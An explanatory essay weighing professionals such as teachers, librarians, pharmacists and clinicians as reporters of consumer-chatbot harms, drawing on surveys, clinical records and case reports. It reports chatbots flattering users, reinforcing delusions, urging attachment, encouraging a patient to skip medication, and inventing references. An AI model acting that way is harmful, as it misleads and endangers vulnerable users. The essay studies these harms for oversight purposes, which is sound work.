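# Teachers, librarians, pharmacists and clinicians as a check on consumer AI

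## What the proposal is and what each party can see

Consumer AI means AI products that the public uses directly, rather than through an employer, school or clinic. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) sorts the conversational ones into general-purpose chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini), companions with a persona (Character.AI, Replika) and voice assistants (Siri, Alexa). People take questions about their health, relationships and schoolwork to chatbots and companions, and usually nobody else reads the answers. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion.

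Some of these people are harmed, and some of those later talk to a teacher, librarian, pharmacist or clinician. A trusted intermediary is a professional like these whom the user already consults and who can notice, correct or report what an AI system did. A trusted person is a relative, friend or carer who has a similar role but no professional training or duties. Using intermediaries as a check on consumer AI would be a form of distributed oversight, which relies on many separate observers who each see a few cases rather than on one central inspector.

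The main argument for involving teachers, librarians, pharmacists and clinicians is that they may see what happened to a user after a chatbot conversation, which the company that runs the chatbot rarely learns. The company can see the conversation, but the professionals rarely do, so neither side can easily connect a particular answer with a particular harm.

### What the developer sees

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft argue in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* that a developer cannot monitor psychological harm directly, because the harm depends on the user's circumstances, may build up over many conversations, and ends in outcomes that the running system does not record. They instead measure the model's behaviour, using eight kinds of output that could plausibly lead to harm, such as claims to have emotions, appeals to the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, and promises to agree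 with the user whatever the evidence.

Their best detector uses a classifier that needs little compute to pick out suspicious replies, then a language model to confirm or reject them. It flagged 1.5% of replies in a broad sample of chats with older models, and 14.9% in a collection of chats that showed signs of delusion. In that second collection, flagged replies tended to follow one another. After a reply encouraged the user's attachment, the next reply was about seven times as likely as the average reply to do the same.

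A developer with such a tool can follow a conversation as it goes wrong, which a filter that checks one message at a time cannot do. The developer still would not know whether the user lost a job, stopped sleeping or was unaffected. Akpinar and colleagues state that a flag is not evidence of harm, and that finding out which patterns predict bad outcomes would take separate long-term studies of users.

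Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) faced the same limit in *Who's in Charge?*, though they had far more data. Their Anthropic-led study covered 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, but privacy restrictions meant they could only study single transcripts. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and then for signs in the text that this had happened. They found signs of distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and signs of distorted action in 0.018%. Some users had sent personal messages that the chatbot drafted and came back to write that "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues treat both figures as probable lower bounds, since a user who acts on advice and regrets it may never return to say so.

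Developers also can't rely on feedback buttons to find conversations with potential for distortion. Conversations where that potential was moderate or severe received thumbs-up ratings at an above-average rate. Ratings reflect how an answer felt to the user at the time, so flattering answers can be rated highly.

The problem is worst for vulnerable users, meaning people who are more likely to be harmed by an AI system, or less able to notice the harm, because of age, illness, isolation or limited knowledge. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. Their measure is narrower than this definition because it counts only distress or impaired judgement that shows in the transcript. It would miss a fourteen-year-old who asks a calm question and never mentions their age.

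### What the professional sees

Professionals meet these users but may not learn of their AI use at the time. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026), a review of patients' chatbot use and its effect on psychiatric decisions, cites a survey of 1,200 psychologists in which 77% had treated patients who used AI for mental health support. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, most of the young Americans who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told nobody. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that 35 of 42 students with current or past therapy had not told their therapist or counsellor about their chatbot use.

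Kahlon and colleagues add that a patient may mention using a chatbot but leave out what the conversations were about. If the patient is developing delusions, that content may be the earliest and most useful clinical evidence. They base this on case reports, which show that such omissions can happen but not how often.

Professionals do seem able to judge a chatbot's replies when they can read them. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) showed 19 social workers, therapists and psychologists simulated chatbot replies to risky situations that young people commonly face. They identified some replies that were likely to do harm and others that could help. The paper also criticises existing child-safety tests for assuming, without checking, that certain outputs, such as refusals, are the appropriate ones. A social worker may know more than a developer about which replies are appropriate. But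 the study gave practitioners the conversation to read, and they mostly would not see it in their ordinary work.

An obvious objection to the proposal is that users already know both what was said in the conversation and what happened afterward, so one could simply ask them.

The best evidence on that point comes from Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*. They analysed 185 accounts of mental health harm that a support group, the Human Line Project, had collected through an online form. Users wrote 95 of them, and the other 90 were second-hand, written by someone other than the person harmed. Loss of insight, the inability to recognise that one's beliefs have become disordered, was 38 percentage points more common in the second-hand accounts. One explanation they give is that an outsider can report a delusion as one when the person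 in the middle of it cannot. They also allow that outsiders may simply write in about more severe or conspicuous cases.

So users can report harms, and many did, but an outside observer probably catches some that they would miss. The study does not show that the observer should be a professional. At least 81 of the 90 second-hand accounts came from relatives, current or former partners, in-laws and friends, who are trusted persons rather than intermediaries. The form they filled in also illustrates the split in information. It included questions about changes in behaviour, isolation, the type of harm, and whether the person had described the AI as conscious or alive, but none about what the chatbot had written.

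### Correcting, noticing and reporting

People who discuss professionals as a safeguard tend to treat three jobs as one, though each needs different information and produces different results. Suppose a chatbot tells a parent to give too high a dose of a children's painkiller.

If the parent checks the figure with a pharmacist before giving the medicine, the pharmacist can correct it. To do this, the pharmacist needs to know the subject and see the answer, but doesn't need to know why the chatbot went wrong. The correction protects that one child, but the next parent who asks the chatbot may get the same figure.

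If the parent does not check, a doctor may see the child the following day. The doctor then has to recognise the overdose and find out where the dose came from, which may mean asking a question outside the usual routine. The link to the AI is fairly easy to establish in this example, but much harder for a teacher whose pupil has become withdrawn over a term, because no single AI answer stands out and there are many other possible causes.

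Reporting means telling someone who can change the product. Either the doctor or the pharmacist could do this, even if the error was caught in time. A useful report would need details that the other two jobs don't require, such as which product the parent used, when, and ideally the wording of the question and answer, so that the developer can find or reproduce the exchange.

The distinction affects what a study can show. A finding that pharmacists catch most of a chatbot's mistakes would be good news for their customers, but it would not show whether any developer heard about those mistakes. Professions also differ in which job falls to them. A librarian will more often see an answer before anyone has acted on it, while a psychiatrist will more often see the aftermath. Of the three jobs, only reporting can protect people who never speak to a professional.

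### The proposal for a central platform

In July 2025 a group of psychiatrists and AI researchers proposed a formal channel for such reports. Their paper, *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025), is named after the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce. The group argues that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot. The chatbot tends to agree with the user, which strengthens the user's belief. The user then expresses the stronger belief in the next messages, which shape the chatbot's replies.

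To test the idea, the researchers ran 300 simulated ten-turn conversations in which one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played users with different levels of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side raised paranoia on the other. No human took part, and some of the personas given to the simulated chatbot reinforced paranoia, so the result shows that the loop is possible but is weak evidence of how people respond. Two of the researchers also describe seeing similar dynamics in UK clinics among patients with emerging psychosis and mania.

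The proposal is a centralised platform where users and "public-facing professionals (teachers, therapists)" could flag new risks as they emerge. It is modelled on the Yellow Card scheme, through which the UK medicines regulator collects reports of suspected side effects. Librarians and pharmacists are not among the examples, but they are also public-facing professionals. The main text describes the platform in one sentence and compares it with wider calls for monitoring after release. It does not say who would run the platform, what a report would contain or who would have to respond to it.

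One reason for wanting such a check is that, according to Dohnány and colleagues, testing before release cannot cover the variety of real conversations. People can phrase things in endless ways, the same input can produce different outputs, and nobody can tell what a neural network has learned by inspecting it. Tests also tend to use short, scripted exchanges, while real ones may go on for days. Akpinar and colleagues, writing more than a year later, agree that such testing is "finite by design".

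The other reason is that the filters that run after release catch openly dangerous content, such as explicit talk of suicide, but are much less sensitive to a belief that grows a little stronger with every exchange. Clinicians also describe this kind of gradual change. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), some users drift into delusion or suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rarely at one identifiable moment, and others lose sleep or withdraw from people even though no message in the chat looks unsafe.

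The argument that filters miss gradual change has weakened since 2025, because detectors like Microsoft's target such change by adding up small signs across a conversation. But these detectors only improve the developer's view of the conversation, which it could already see. The developer still doesn't learn how the user is doing outside it, and this is now the stronger reason for a reporting platform.

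Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that "many aspects of our proposal are speculative". The doubts they list are mostly about the theory: how common the feedback loop is, who it affects, and how that will change as chatbots become more personal. They offer no evidence on whether teachers and therapists would send reports or whether companies would act on them.

One of the paper's authors works at Microsoft AI, two at Google DeepMind, and two at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. These authors are well placed to know the limits of company testing, but their employers would also benefit, in a sense, if the public took on some of the fault-finding. The paper also asks developers to carry out their own surveillance after release, so it does not present the platform as a replacement.

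### From disclosure to a changed product

Any platform like this works only if every step in a chain succeeds. The user tells the professional about using the chatbot, either unprompted or when asked. The professional recognises that the chatbot may have contributed to the harm and reports it. Someone combines that report with others and sees a pattern. A developer or regulator then acts.

Losses over the first three steps multiply. If half of affected users disclose the harm, professionals recognise half of those cases, and they report half of what they recognise, one harm in eight is reported. If the rate at each step is one in ten, one harm in a thousand is reported. Drug-safety specialists call the missing share under-reporting. These calculations include only users who see a professional, and in more than half of the accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied, the person had become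 socially isolated.

The proposal could still work if most problem conversations never led to a report, because there are so many of them. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. Those conversations would not necessarily cause harm, but if even one in ten thousand of them led to a report, seven or eight reports would come in every day. A few similar reports can be enough to justify an investigation.

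At the fourth step, the reports have to be worth combining. Each would be a spontaneous report, an account from someone who happened to notice a suspected harm outside any planned study. It describes an adverse event, which is a harm that followed the use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. Deciding how likely it is that the product contributed requires a structured judgement called a causality assessment. A pattern across reports that suggests a new harm is called a signal, and it is a reason to investigate, not proof. Turning a count of reports into a rate also requires the denominator, the number of people exposed to the product. Morrin and colleagues describe their 185 accounts as preliminary signal detection, and don't claim to measure how common these harms are or to show that chatbots caused them.

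## Whether professionals learn that someone is using a chatbot

Two of the American surveys already mentioned seem to conflict on how often professionals learn that someone uses a chatbot. Most young users in one survey had told nobody, but most psychologists in the other had patients who talked about it.

### What young people say they have told others

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, JAMA Pediatrics, June 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of a nationally representative panel of Americans aged 12 to 21. Of the 1,727 people invited, 1,009 finished the questionnaire. According to *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), a release from RAND, which ran the survey, the question covered advice or help "when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed", which includes much ordinary unhappiness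 as well as illness.

Of those surveyed, 19.2% had used a chatbot in this way, or about 8.2 million people nationally. Almost the same share, 19.8%, had received counselling from a mental health professional. Chatbot use was 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier, though Kahlon and colleagues note that the wording changed slightly. In the newer survey, 42.8% of chatbot users sought such advice at least monthly.

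Most of the young people who had used a chatbot for mental health advice, 63.3%, had not told anyone. AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026), a news report on the study, adds that 28.0% had told friends and 16.4% had told a trusted adult, such as a parent, teacher or physician. Some had told both, so the figures add up to more than 100%. At most about one user in six had told a professional, and the real share is lower if some of them told only a parent. The survey reached only roughly 190 users, so 16.4% is about 30 people.

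The survey gives some reason to doubt that people who don't tell a professional about their chatbot use simply lack one to tell. Respondents who had spoken to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months had 1.89 times the odds of having used a chatbot for it (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). If 17% of those without such a conversation had used a chatbot, for example, these odds would imply about 28% of those with one. Distress probably leads people to do both. The finding matters for distributed oversight because a physician was already discussing mental health with some of these users, and chatbots may simply not have come up.

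How often physicians missed that chance is unknown. Kahlon and colleagues point out that the survey did not ask specifically about telling a physician. Because the survey asked whether respondents had ever used a chatbot, some may also have started after the visit. The survey of 42 students mentioned earlier addresses the point more directly but is tiny.

The RAND survey doesn't show how often people harmed by a chatbot's advice tell a professional, because it can't separate them from other users. In the survey, 91.7% of users rated the advice somewhat or very helpful, so many may have seen nothing worth mentioning. People who come to harm might tell a professional more often, because they need help, or less often, because they don't recognise what has happened to them.

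### What psychologists hear

The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports on the association's April 2026 survey of 1,242 licensed psychologists. Of those surveyed, 77% had patients who used AI, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. About 39% had talked with patients who used it to diagnose themselves, and 35% had patients who treated it as an additional mental health professional.

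These are shares of psychologists who had at least one such patient, and they can be high even when very few patients speak up. If every psychologist had 40 patients, each with a 3.6% chance of mentioning a chatbot, about 77% of psychologists would hear about it from at least one patient. The two surveys therefore don't conflict, since most psychologists can hear from somebody even if most young users keep quiet. They also cover different populations, as the APA asked only about people already in therapy and RAND's sample included many who were not.

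Scientific American and epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026) both report that, among surveyed psychologists whose patients used chatbots for companionship or mental health support, 36% had noticed dependency on a chatbot and 15% had noticed distorted thinking or delusions. The shares of all 1,242 psychologists surveyed would be lower. Neither figure measures what proportion of patients became dependent or deluded, or shows that the chatbot was the cause.

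Even so, the 15% is encouraging for anyone who wants professionals to send reports. The smaller group must include the 35% whose patients used AI as an extra therapist, or about 435 psychologists, so 15% of the group is at least about 65 people. Each had seen at least one case they might have reported. By comparison, Morrin and colleagues had 185 accounts to work with.

Only 6.3% of the psychologists the APA invited completed its survey, and those with a striking case had more reason to reply. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* (2026) reports that in early 2026 a much lower share of mental health professionals, a third, had met patients who used AI for mental health. That survey had just 97 responses, so it is no more reliable, but the gap suggests that readers should not rely heavily on the exact 77%.

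### Doctors, teachers, pharmacists and librarians

The most detailed evidence on whether adults tell their doctors about using AI comes from Poland. *Generative AI use before medical visits* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) surveyed 1,044 adults, recruited mostly through Instagram. Of the 519 who had used AI before a medical visit, 82.5% said they had not told the physician and 11.9% said they had.

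The researchers warn against treating 82.5% as the rate at which patients withhold their AI use from doctors, because the survey didn't confirm that a visit took place. Some respondents may have had no doctor to tell. However, the figure was almost the same (82.7%) among the 284 who said they had never skipped a visit because of an AI answer. The sample was younger and probably more enthusiastic about AI than the Polish population as a whole.

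Some patients deliberately hide their AI use from their doctors. Zocdoc, a doctor-booking company, commissioned a survey in the United States and presented it in *The Health Secret 1 in 5 Patients Keep From Their Doctors*. Pennic (2026) reports in *Zocdoc Report* that 23% had hidden AI use from their doctor and another 24% had not but would.

In schools, the evidence is mostly about what staff notice. EMARKETER's *AI chatbots are becoming a go-to support tool for students* reports that 60% of US educators in one survey said students were confiding in AI instead of in teachers, counsellors or parents. Among school leaders, 45% had seen students become emotionally attached to chatbots. As with the psychologists, a staff member could say yes on the basis of one pupil. The survey had 353 US participants and came from Linewize, a digital safety company with a commercial interest in the problem.

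The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, surveyed about 800 teachers, 1,000 high-school students and 1,000 parents, according to WBHM's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship*. Of the students, 42% said that they or someone they knew had used AI for companionship. Futurism reports that two thirds of the parents had no idea how their children used AI, so teachers can't rely on parents to tell them. Few teachers are prepared to respond when they do find out. Newser's *High-School Kids Are Dating AI Now* reports that 11% had training in how to address harmful use.

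Newser reports that many teenagers had confided in AI on school-issued devices, unaware that the school might be tracking them. A school could therefore learn of a pupil's chatbot use without the pupil telling anyone. But these figures don't show how many pupils tell a teacher, which we would need to know to assess the proposal.

There seems to be no comparable figure for pharmacists. Research on pharmacists and AI tends to be about their own use of it. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Nearly three-quarters of pharmacists concerned about use of AI in practice* (2026) covers a Royal College of Pharmacy survey of that kind, in which only 3 of the 141 respondents worked in community pharmacy, where members of the public walk in with questions. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacy practice in the Middle East*, a review, likewise found that most studies measured pharmacists' knowledge of AI, attitudes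 towards it or willingness to adopt it.

None of these surveys covers librarians. A librarian might find out, for example, when someone asks for a book that a chatbot invented. That reader has no secret to disclose and may mention the chatbot freely.

It is also unclear whether older people who use chatbots for health tell their doctors. People aged 65 and over made up less than 5% of the Polish sample, or about 48 respondents. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 17% of Americans in that age group used chatbots for health in June 2026, against 44% of those under 30. AARP (2026), an organisation for older Americans, asked about disclosure by providers instead and found that only 9% of people aged 50 and over had ever heard a provider explain that AI was part of their care.

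### People with no professional to tell

Some users turn to a chatbot because they can't see a professional. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March. Among those who had used AI for health information in the past year, 18% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. The figure was 38% for users under 30 and 6% for those aged 50 and over. Cost was a major reason for 19% of users, and for 32% of those with household incomes below $40,000.

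Mental health has the same problem. In KFF's poll, 30% of uninsured adults had asked AI for mental health advice, about twice the share of insured adults. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) blames a shortage of providers, especially in rural areas, and a system that discourages them from accepting insurance. Of the people in the poll who had asked AI about their mental health, only 42% followed up with a mental health professional. Of those who had asked about their physical health, 58% followed up with a doctor or other provider.

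A chatbot can also talk someone out of seeing a professional. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 15% of American adults use chatbots to help decide whether to go to a doctor. In the Polish survey, 28% of those who had used AI before a medical visit said they had at some point given up a visit because the AI suggested they didn't need one. Some of those decisions were surely right. But if a chatbot wrongly says that a symptom is harmless, it keeps the patient away from the clinician who might have caught the mistake. A false alarm makes a visit more likely, and about half of the same group had booked one sooner after using AI. Reports from clinicians would therefore probably include too many false alarms and too few cases of false reassurance, which can be the more dangerous error.

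Young adults may be the hardest group to reach. In the RAND survey, the odds of having used a chatbot for mental health advice were 3.65 times as high among people aged 18 to 21 as among those aged 12 to 14. Many people aged 18 to 21 have left school, where a teacher would have seen them most days, and have not yet found a regular doctor. Pharmacists and public librarians could help, because people can usually see them without an appointment or insurance, but there is less evidence about them than about teachers or clinicians.

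### Asking as a matter of routine

The usual remedy is for professionals to ask. Michigan Public's *How are you using AI?* (2026) describes a JAMA Psychiatry paper in which Shaddy Saba and William Weeks argue that mental health professionals should ask about AI just as they ask about sleep, diet, exercise and alcohol. Saba suggests that a therapist say that many people use tools like ChatGPT for emotional support, and then ask, "Is that the case for you? Have you tried that?" The therapist would then ask what the patient found helpful and whether anything was unhelpful or problematic. An APA official called the advice "very aligned" with the association's own.

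UMass Chan Medical School's *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support*, written by clinicians, recommends assuming that a teenager uses a chatbot. It says "Do you talk to chatbots?" can sound judgemental, and prefers "When you use chatbots like ChatGPT, what do you talk about?" It also suggests asking whether anything has ever felt "uncomfortable, confusing or surprising", which is probably the most useful question for oversight because it could bring out a particular bad answer from the chatbot.

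Kahlon and colleagues want clinicians to find out what the patient actually typed, which a yes on an intake form would not show, and to return to the subject at later visits. The script in *Addressing client AI use in therapy*, which the therapy company Rula wrote for its therapists, ends by inviting clients to bring in their prompts and the chatbot's responses. A therapist who sees the exchange has much of what a developer would need to investigate it.

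Professionals have the most reason to ask patients about chatbot use when patients are least likely to mention it. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 18% of American adults, more than half of those who use chatbots for health, use them for health information they are uncomfortable talking about. Tom Insel, a former director of the National Institute of Mental Health, told Michigan Public that people talk to chatbots about subjects they can't discuss with others for fear of judgement. These subjects may include suicidal thoughts.

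Whether asking actually gets more people to disclose is much less certain. Kahlon and colleagues found no validated screening questions, and they describe the assessment of chatbot use as expert opinion that nobody has yet shown to improve psychiatric outcomes. The best clue is indirect. When Wójcik and colleagues asked the 428 people who had answered no why they hadn't told a physician, only 30.4% chose "The physician did not ask". Far more, 87.9%, feared a negative reaction, and 72.7% did not want to undermine the physician's authority. (They could pick several reasons.)

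Asking might reach fewer than a third of the silent patients. I think the evidence suggests it would reach more only if the question also eased their fear of telling the doctor. A friendly question might do that by showing that the doctor expects the answer to be yes, while a disapproving one could increase the fear. Zocdoc's survey offers some support for the friendly approach. It found that 77% of providers felt positively about patients using AI for health, so many patients may fear a reaction they would not get. This reassurance won't help someone whose real fear is that the professional will have to report what they say.

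A trial could settle much of this. Some clinics would ask every patient about chatbot use while others carried on as usual. Researchers would then compare how many patients in each group disclosed their use and how many showed the clinician a conversation.

The questions would also have to suit the setting. A therapist has a full session and can come back to the subject next time. A pharmacist with a queue might ask only when a customer wants an unusual dose or combination of medicines, and a librarian only when a reference can't be found. The pharmacist or librarian could probably just ask, "Where did you get this?"

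## Recognising that a chatbot contributed to a harm

A professional who learns that someone used a chatbot still has to work out whether it contributed to the harm. Sometimes they can look this up, but in cases of mental illness the answer may stay uncertain even after doctors have read the conversation.

### References that do not exist

Librarians have the easiest cases because they can search a catalogue for the books and articles that chatbots sometimes invent. Emilia Marcyk, head of reference services at Michigan State University Libraries, explained her method in WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026). She works out where the article would be if it were real, looks there, and tells the reader if she doesn't see it. She can't prove "definitively" that the article doesn't exist, but for published work this search is usually good enough.

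A failed search is less convincing evidence of fabrication for archival documents. A journal article leaves traces in many databases and libraries, while a letter may exist as a single copy in one archive. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told Vergano, in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, that it is "much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose archives many historians use, has the same problem. Its *Important notice* warns that chatbots invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even platforms that never existed. It adds that a missing reference does not mean the organisation is withholding information, presumably because some researchers had drawn that conclusion.

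A reference that appears false also wasn't necessarily made up by an AI. The citation may be incomplete, or the document may be in another institution. In *Librarians, We Have a Hallucination Problem*, Ojala (2026) recalls "O. Uplavici", a scholar who never existed. Someone who knew no Czech had mistaken the title of an 1887 paper for its author, and nobody corrected the error until 1938.

Even when an AI invented a reference, the reader who asks a librarian for it may never have used a chatbot. 404 Media's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books* describes a librarian whose patrons kept asking for the same fake titles. The titles came from a summer reading list that a freelancer had produced with AI and two American newspapers had circulated. Ojala notes that invented citations now turn up in Google Scholar too. A librarian can establish the error fairly quickly, but would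 therefore have to ask where the reference came from before a report could be useful to any developer.

In December 2025, the Library of Virginia estimated that ChatGPT had generated 15% of the reference questions it received by email, which is the best-known figure for how often this happens. The estimate covers all questions that staff believed a chatbot had written, only some of which contained invented citations. In a 2026 post, the library reported that such questions were still increasing, without giving a new percentage, and that outright falsehoods may be less common than in the early days of chatbots. Both can be true if many more people now use chatbots and each answer is more reliable.

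A group led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University checked the references of papers in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023. The tenfold rise reflects both how many authors used AI without checking its output and how often the models invented references. Most of the early 2026 papers were probably written with models from 2025 or before, so the figure is a poor guide to current models.

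Better models may make some errors harder to catch. Marcyk finds that invented references have become more plausible. Price (2026) quotes a commentator, Hosseini, who calls wholly invented citations "low-hanging fruit" and worries more about AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete. If a chatbot cites a real book for a claim the book doesn't make, a catalogue search will confirm only that the book exists. The librarian would have to read the relevant pages to catch the error.

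### What psychiatric staff write down

Clinicians have no catalogue to check a patient against, but their notes give some idea of how often they connect a chatbot with a patient's illness. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, describes a study in which Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the notes of a Danish regional psychiatric service for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. The search found 181 notes on 126 patients, out of more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients from September 2022 to June 2025.

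Two of the researchers read these notes independently and discussed any disagreements. They judged that 38 patients had experienced potentially harmful consequences. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). They also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms, and 20 who had used them for practical tasks.

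A patient could be among the 38 only if the chatbot came up in an appointment and someone wrote it down in words that the search would find. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, and only 0.23% of the patients had a note that mentioned one, though many more had probably used one. So 38 out of 54,000, or 0.07%, is not a reliable estimate of the share of psychiatric patients whom chatbots harm. The 54,000 are also the wrong denominator for the risk of using a chatbot, because they include patients who never did.

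The 38 cases don't prove that chatbots caused harm either. Nobody knows how these patients would have fared without a chatbot, and the illness may sometimes have come first. A person who is becoming manic may sleep little and talk for hours, so heavy chatbot use could be an early symptom. The researchers also counted cases in which the chatbot was merely the subject of a delusion.

Mentions of harmful use in the notes rose over time. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among staff and calls the known cases "the tip of the iceberg". Anyone who collects reports from professionals will also find it hard to tell whether a rising count reflects more harm or just more attention to it.

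Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) have since tried to separate some of these possibilities in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. They searched the records, up to April 2026, of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States. They then sorted the patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder by how AI appeared in their notes. In 28 patients, chatbot use seemed to have worsened the psychosis. Another 28 had delusions that involved AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used a chatbot for something unrelated, such as finding recipes.

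The first group makes up 0.013% of all the patients, fairly close to the 0.020% for the 11 patients with delusions in the Danish study. But both studies depend on what staff happened to record, so the shares may be similar only because staff in the two places overlook chatbots about equally often.

The Vanderbilt study also suggests why recognition is difficult. Of the 28 patients, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, so their doctors had no earlier episode to compare it with. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing or emerging symptoms in 18 patients and had triggered new symptoms in only three, who had previously been healthy. To recognise amplification, a clinician has to estimate how ill the patient would have been without the chatbot.

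### The bromide case

A chatbot's part in a physical illness can be easier to trace, though still easy to miss. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history and at first reported taking no medicines or supplements. His blood test showed far too much chloride, which didn't fit the rest of his results.

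Over the next day he became more paranoid, began to hallucinate and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. With help from poison control specialists, the doctors concluded that the chloride reading was probably false. Bromide, which is chemically similar and was once common in sedatives, can register as chloride on the standard test. A bromide test eventually found 1,700 milligrams per litre of blood, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

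The man did not mention ChatGPT until he had begun to improve. He had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced the salt with sodium bromide bought online and ate it for three months. He recalled reading that bromide could replace chloride, though the doctors thought the answer was probably about other uses, such as cleaning.

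The clinicians never saw the patient's conversation with the chatbot. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know.

The doctors had identified the likely poison and begun treating the man before they heard about the chatbot. To treat him, they needed to know what he had swallowed, but not who or what had suggested it. Another patient with the same illness could recover fully and go home without anyone learning that a chatbot was involved. Even excellent care may not lead to a report about the AI unless someone asks where the patient got the idea.

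### Relatives, partners and other observers

In several published psychiatric cases, clinicians learned about the chatbot from people who had watched the patient at home or spent time winning their trust. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital with grandiose delusions and hallucinations. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. Some of its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

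*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old whose psychosis had barely responded to six weeks of medication. His parents had noticed that he was becoming secretive and spending most evenings with a chatbot. A peer-support worker on the clinical team then got to know him and learned that the chatbot, which he called Noah, had encouraged him to skip doses. Missed doses probably explained at least part of the apparent treatment failure. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas recommend that clinicians ask heavy digital users about chatbots whenever early treatment seems to fail.

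In the 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied, loss of insight appeared in 60.0% of the second-hand accounts, against 22.1% of the first-hand ones. Outsiders may be better at recognising a delusion, or they may write in about worse cases. The evidence for the second explanation is mixed. Hospital admission was about equally common in both groups (20.0% of first-hand and 22.2% of second-hand accounts), as was involuntary admission. But relationship breakdown was much more common in the second-hand accounts, and so was isolation, at 84.4% against 30.5%. The form for outsiders asked directly about isolation, and the two forms differed in other ways, so some of these gaps may come from the questions. I think users' failure to recognise their own delusions probably explains part of the gap in insight, but we can't tell from this study how much.

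Outsiders also seem to know less about what the chatbot did. Twenty of the first-hand accounts described it as encouraging harm, compared with one of the second-hand accounts. The forms may again explain part of this difference, but a partner could plausibly notice that someone had stopped sleeping without seeing the messages that kept them awake. A good report would combine both kinds of account, and a clinician who talks to the patient and the family is well placed to write one.

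The outsiders in the study were mostly relatives and partners. Østergaard has likewise heard from chatbot users and "especially from their relatives" since 2023, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. Professionals, like relatives, are not caught up in the delusion, but they usually see the person far less often. Only 55 of the 185 accounts mentioned that the person had seen a health professional. The true number may be higher, since the accounts were often brief, but the study offers little support for relying on professionals to notice these harms without help from families.

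### How far clinicians agree

If different clinicians reach different conclusions about the same person, a collection of their reports will be hard to interpret. Morrin and colleagues had pairs of clinicians read each account separately and record whether it described delusions. The pairs agreed 70.8% of the time.

Some of that agreement would have happened by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

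kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. For delusions it was 0.52, so the clinicians achieved roughly half of the possible improvement over chance. That kappa implies that they would have agreed on about 39% of the accounts by chance alone.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare events. The raters agreed 93.5% of the time on whether an account described harm to other people, but kappa was only 0.27. Nearly all the accounts described no such harm, so two people who almost always answered "not mentioned" would agree on most of them without reading carefully.

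Agreement was much better on concrete facts, such as lost sleep (kappa 0.80) and involuntary admission (0.78), than on judgements, such as whether the chatbot had encouraged harm (0.44) and whether this was the person's first mental illness (0.35). Those two judgements are among the things a developer or regulator would most want to know.

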